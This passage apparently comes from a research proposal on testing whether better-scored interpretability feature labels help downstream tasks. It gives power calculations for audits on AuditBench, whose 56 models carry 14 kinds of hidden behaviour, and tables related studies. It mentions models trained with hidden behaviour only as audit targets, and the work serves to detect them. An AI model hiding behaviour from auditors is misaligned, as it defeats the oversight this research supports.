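With $\rho = 0.3$ and $\tau = 0.05$, the factor is 1.5 and the detectable difference is about 7.9 points. With $\tau = 0.1$, the detectable difference is about 9.8 points.

Running more audits of the same models has limited value here. If $\tau$ is 0.05, even an unlimited number of runs on 56 models could not reliably detect a difference below about 5.8 points. To detect smaller differences, researchers would need more models, preferably with more kinds of hidden behaviour, since AuditBench's 56 models cover only 14.

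### The closest existing studies

Several studies already contain part of this design:

| Study | What it compares | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Movva and colleagues | High-scoring and low-scoring labels for the same features | A task that differs clearly from the scoring test |
| Gur-Arieh and colleagues | Labels from several methods for the same features | A task in which someone uses the labels |
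| Birardi and Paulo | Correct and shuffled labels for the same features | Explanation scores and labels of intermediate quality |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | Auditing with and without labels | Rival labels and their scores |
| Karvonen and colleagues | Predicting the effects of prompt edits with and without labels | Rival labels and their scores |

Movva and colleagues come closest to testing the score. Karvonen and colleagues' test is the most convenient to extend, since researchers could replace the labels and rerun the same predictions, but the existing labels didn't help in that test. If even good labels don't help with a task, comparing them with worse ones will probably show no difference, and researchers would learn little about tasks where labels do help.

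Birardi and Paulo's experiment may therefore be a better starting point. In its earlier version, using labels to choose features raised the success rate from 12% to 69%, a large enough gain that differences in label quality could have a measurable effect. If high-scoring labels succeeded 69% of the time and low-scoring ones 55%, about 185 independent swaps per condition would be enough to detect the difference. The real number would be higher because many swaps involve the same states, but the main experiment included 2,450 pairs. A program selects the features by name, so a separate experiment would still be needed to test whether better-scored labels help a person who can also read the passages.
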